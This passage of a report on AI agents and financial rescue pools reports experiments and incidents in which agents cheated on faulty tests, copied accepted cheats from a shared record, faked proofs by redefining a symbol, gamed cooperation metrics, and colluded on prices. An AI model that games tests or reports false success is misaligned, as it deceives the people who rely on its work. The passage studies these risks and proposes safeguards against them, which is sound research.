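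Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of accepted and rejected work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

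Many agents still cheated after the cheat was rejected, because they could see from the record how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96 percent to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. One agent in each network cheated from the start. The share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 percent copied one labeled as accepted in the record.

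These experiments probably overstate how easily cheating would spread in ordinary work. Agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating. About four-fifths of them used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

Similar things have happened outside Vaid's tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents at Google's AI laboratory that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a symbol. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs and reused them. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

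It can be hard to tell whether agents in such cases learned to cheat from others or were already trying to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which bad behavior seems to have spread through a message board. But the agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments are better evidence of copying because they changed what the agents saw and kept the task the same.

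A rescue fund that relied on a shared record would face this problem too. If an agent got a loan by pledging the same invoice twice, and the record showed the loan as approved, other agents could read the record and learn the trick. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and thinks researchers should study whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading. A fund could likewise keep its approval tests private. But the clearinghouses' secrecy hid weak banks from depositors, and hiding the tests would make it harder for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

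### Contracts, collateral and inspection

Software can do some of a rescue committee's work better than bankers could. A program can hold both sides of a trade and release them together, so neither party has to deliver and then wait for payment. This removes the risk that clearinghouse members faced between exchanging checks and settling.

Members can also pay their contributions in advance, so that they cannot free ride when a crisis comes and nobody has to persuade them overnight. In experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Tewolde and colleagues, agents cooperated more when software enforced their commitments, which supports this part of the case. But neither group tested a rescue with real money and owners who could go to court.

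Paying in advance is expensive when failures are correlated. In the example of the 100 firms, a pool large enough to cover the shared flaw needs $400,000 from each. If that money could earn 5 percentage points more elsewhere, each firm gives up $20,000 a year, which equals its expected yearly loss from agent failures. The firms still have to pay for the failures too. Many would probably prefer a smaller pool and hope for outside help.

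The other advantage is fast inspection. In 1907 Benjamin Strong's team had about four hours to examine the books of the Trust Company of America. A program could compare every member's debts and collateral each minute, but this helps only if the records are right. Aave's records, for example, were up to date but overvalued the stolen tokens.

Agents may also learn to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Gallego in which agents exploited the definitions of measures meant to encourage cooperation, without making the group better off. A fund that lends to any agent with enough recorded collateral gives agents an incentive to do the same.

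### Faster than any meeting

The 1998 rescue took five days from the first calls to the agreement. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue from a theoretical model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI will make crises faster and more severe. AI systems that process information quickly and rely on shared data can reach the same conclusion at about the same time, and each gains by acting before the others. This adds to existing market weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and a lack of information about who owes what.

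A partial precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in American share prices. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the wider economy. They want limits set beforehand, because people will often be too slow to step in.

Danielsson and Uthemann draw a similar conclusion for central banks in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024). Central banks prefer to decide case by case, but that may take too long. The paper proposes lending facilities with rules set in advance, so that they would respond to stress immediately. A private pool could copy the rules, but unlike a central bank it could run out of money.

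Suppose a pool automatically lends an agent up to $500,000 whenever the agent's cash falls below $10,000, against collateral worth a third more than the loan. The loan could arrive within a second. But the agent's owner could trigger the rule by moving cash elsewhere to get a cheap loan, and the program might lend to an insolvent firm whose collateral was about to lose its value. The nineteenth-century committees were slow partly because they were trying to avoid such loans.

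Another option is to stop trading until people can catch up. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which pause a market automatically, to limit panic withdrawals. A pause of a few hours would give the members of a pool time to talk and the owners of faulty agents time to fix them. Like the suspensions of 1893 and 1907, it would hurt people who needed their money in the meantime.

### When cooperation becomes collusion

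Agents that can agree quickly may also collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as one of the main risks when AI systems deal with one another, along with failures to coordinate and open conflict, and includes a case study of pricing algorithms at German gas stations. Anand and colleagues contrast this kind of collusion, in which sellers gain at their customers' expense, with a run, in which the agents' matching choices hurt the agents themselves.

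A rescue pool could make collusion easier. Suppose the agents of two medicine suppliers belong to the same pool and can see each other's cash so they can lend quickly in an emergency. Each can then tell when the other is too short of money for a price war, and both can keep their prices high. The coalitions that Fu and colleagues tested worked partly by letting members see one another's positions. An independent committee could hold this information instead, and the pool's rules could restrict its members to agreements about emergency loans. It is also an inference that these safeguards would work, and the committee might still favor its friends, as critics accused Morgan of doing in 1907.

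Firms outside the pool could suffer even if its members never discuss prices. A pool that wants to avoid correlated failures has good reason to turn away firms that use a popular model or have no track record. Customers of those firms would know that nobody had promised to help the firms and might leave at the first rumor of trouble, as depositors did at banks that the clearinghouses had left out.
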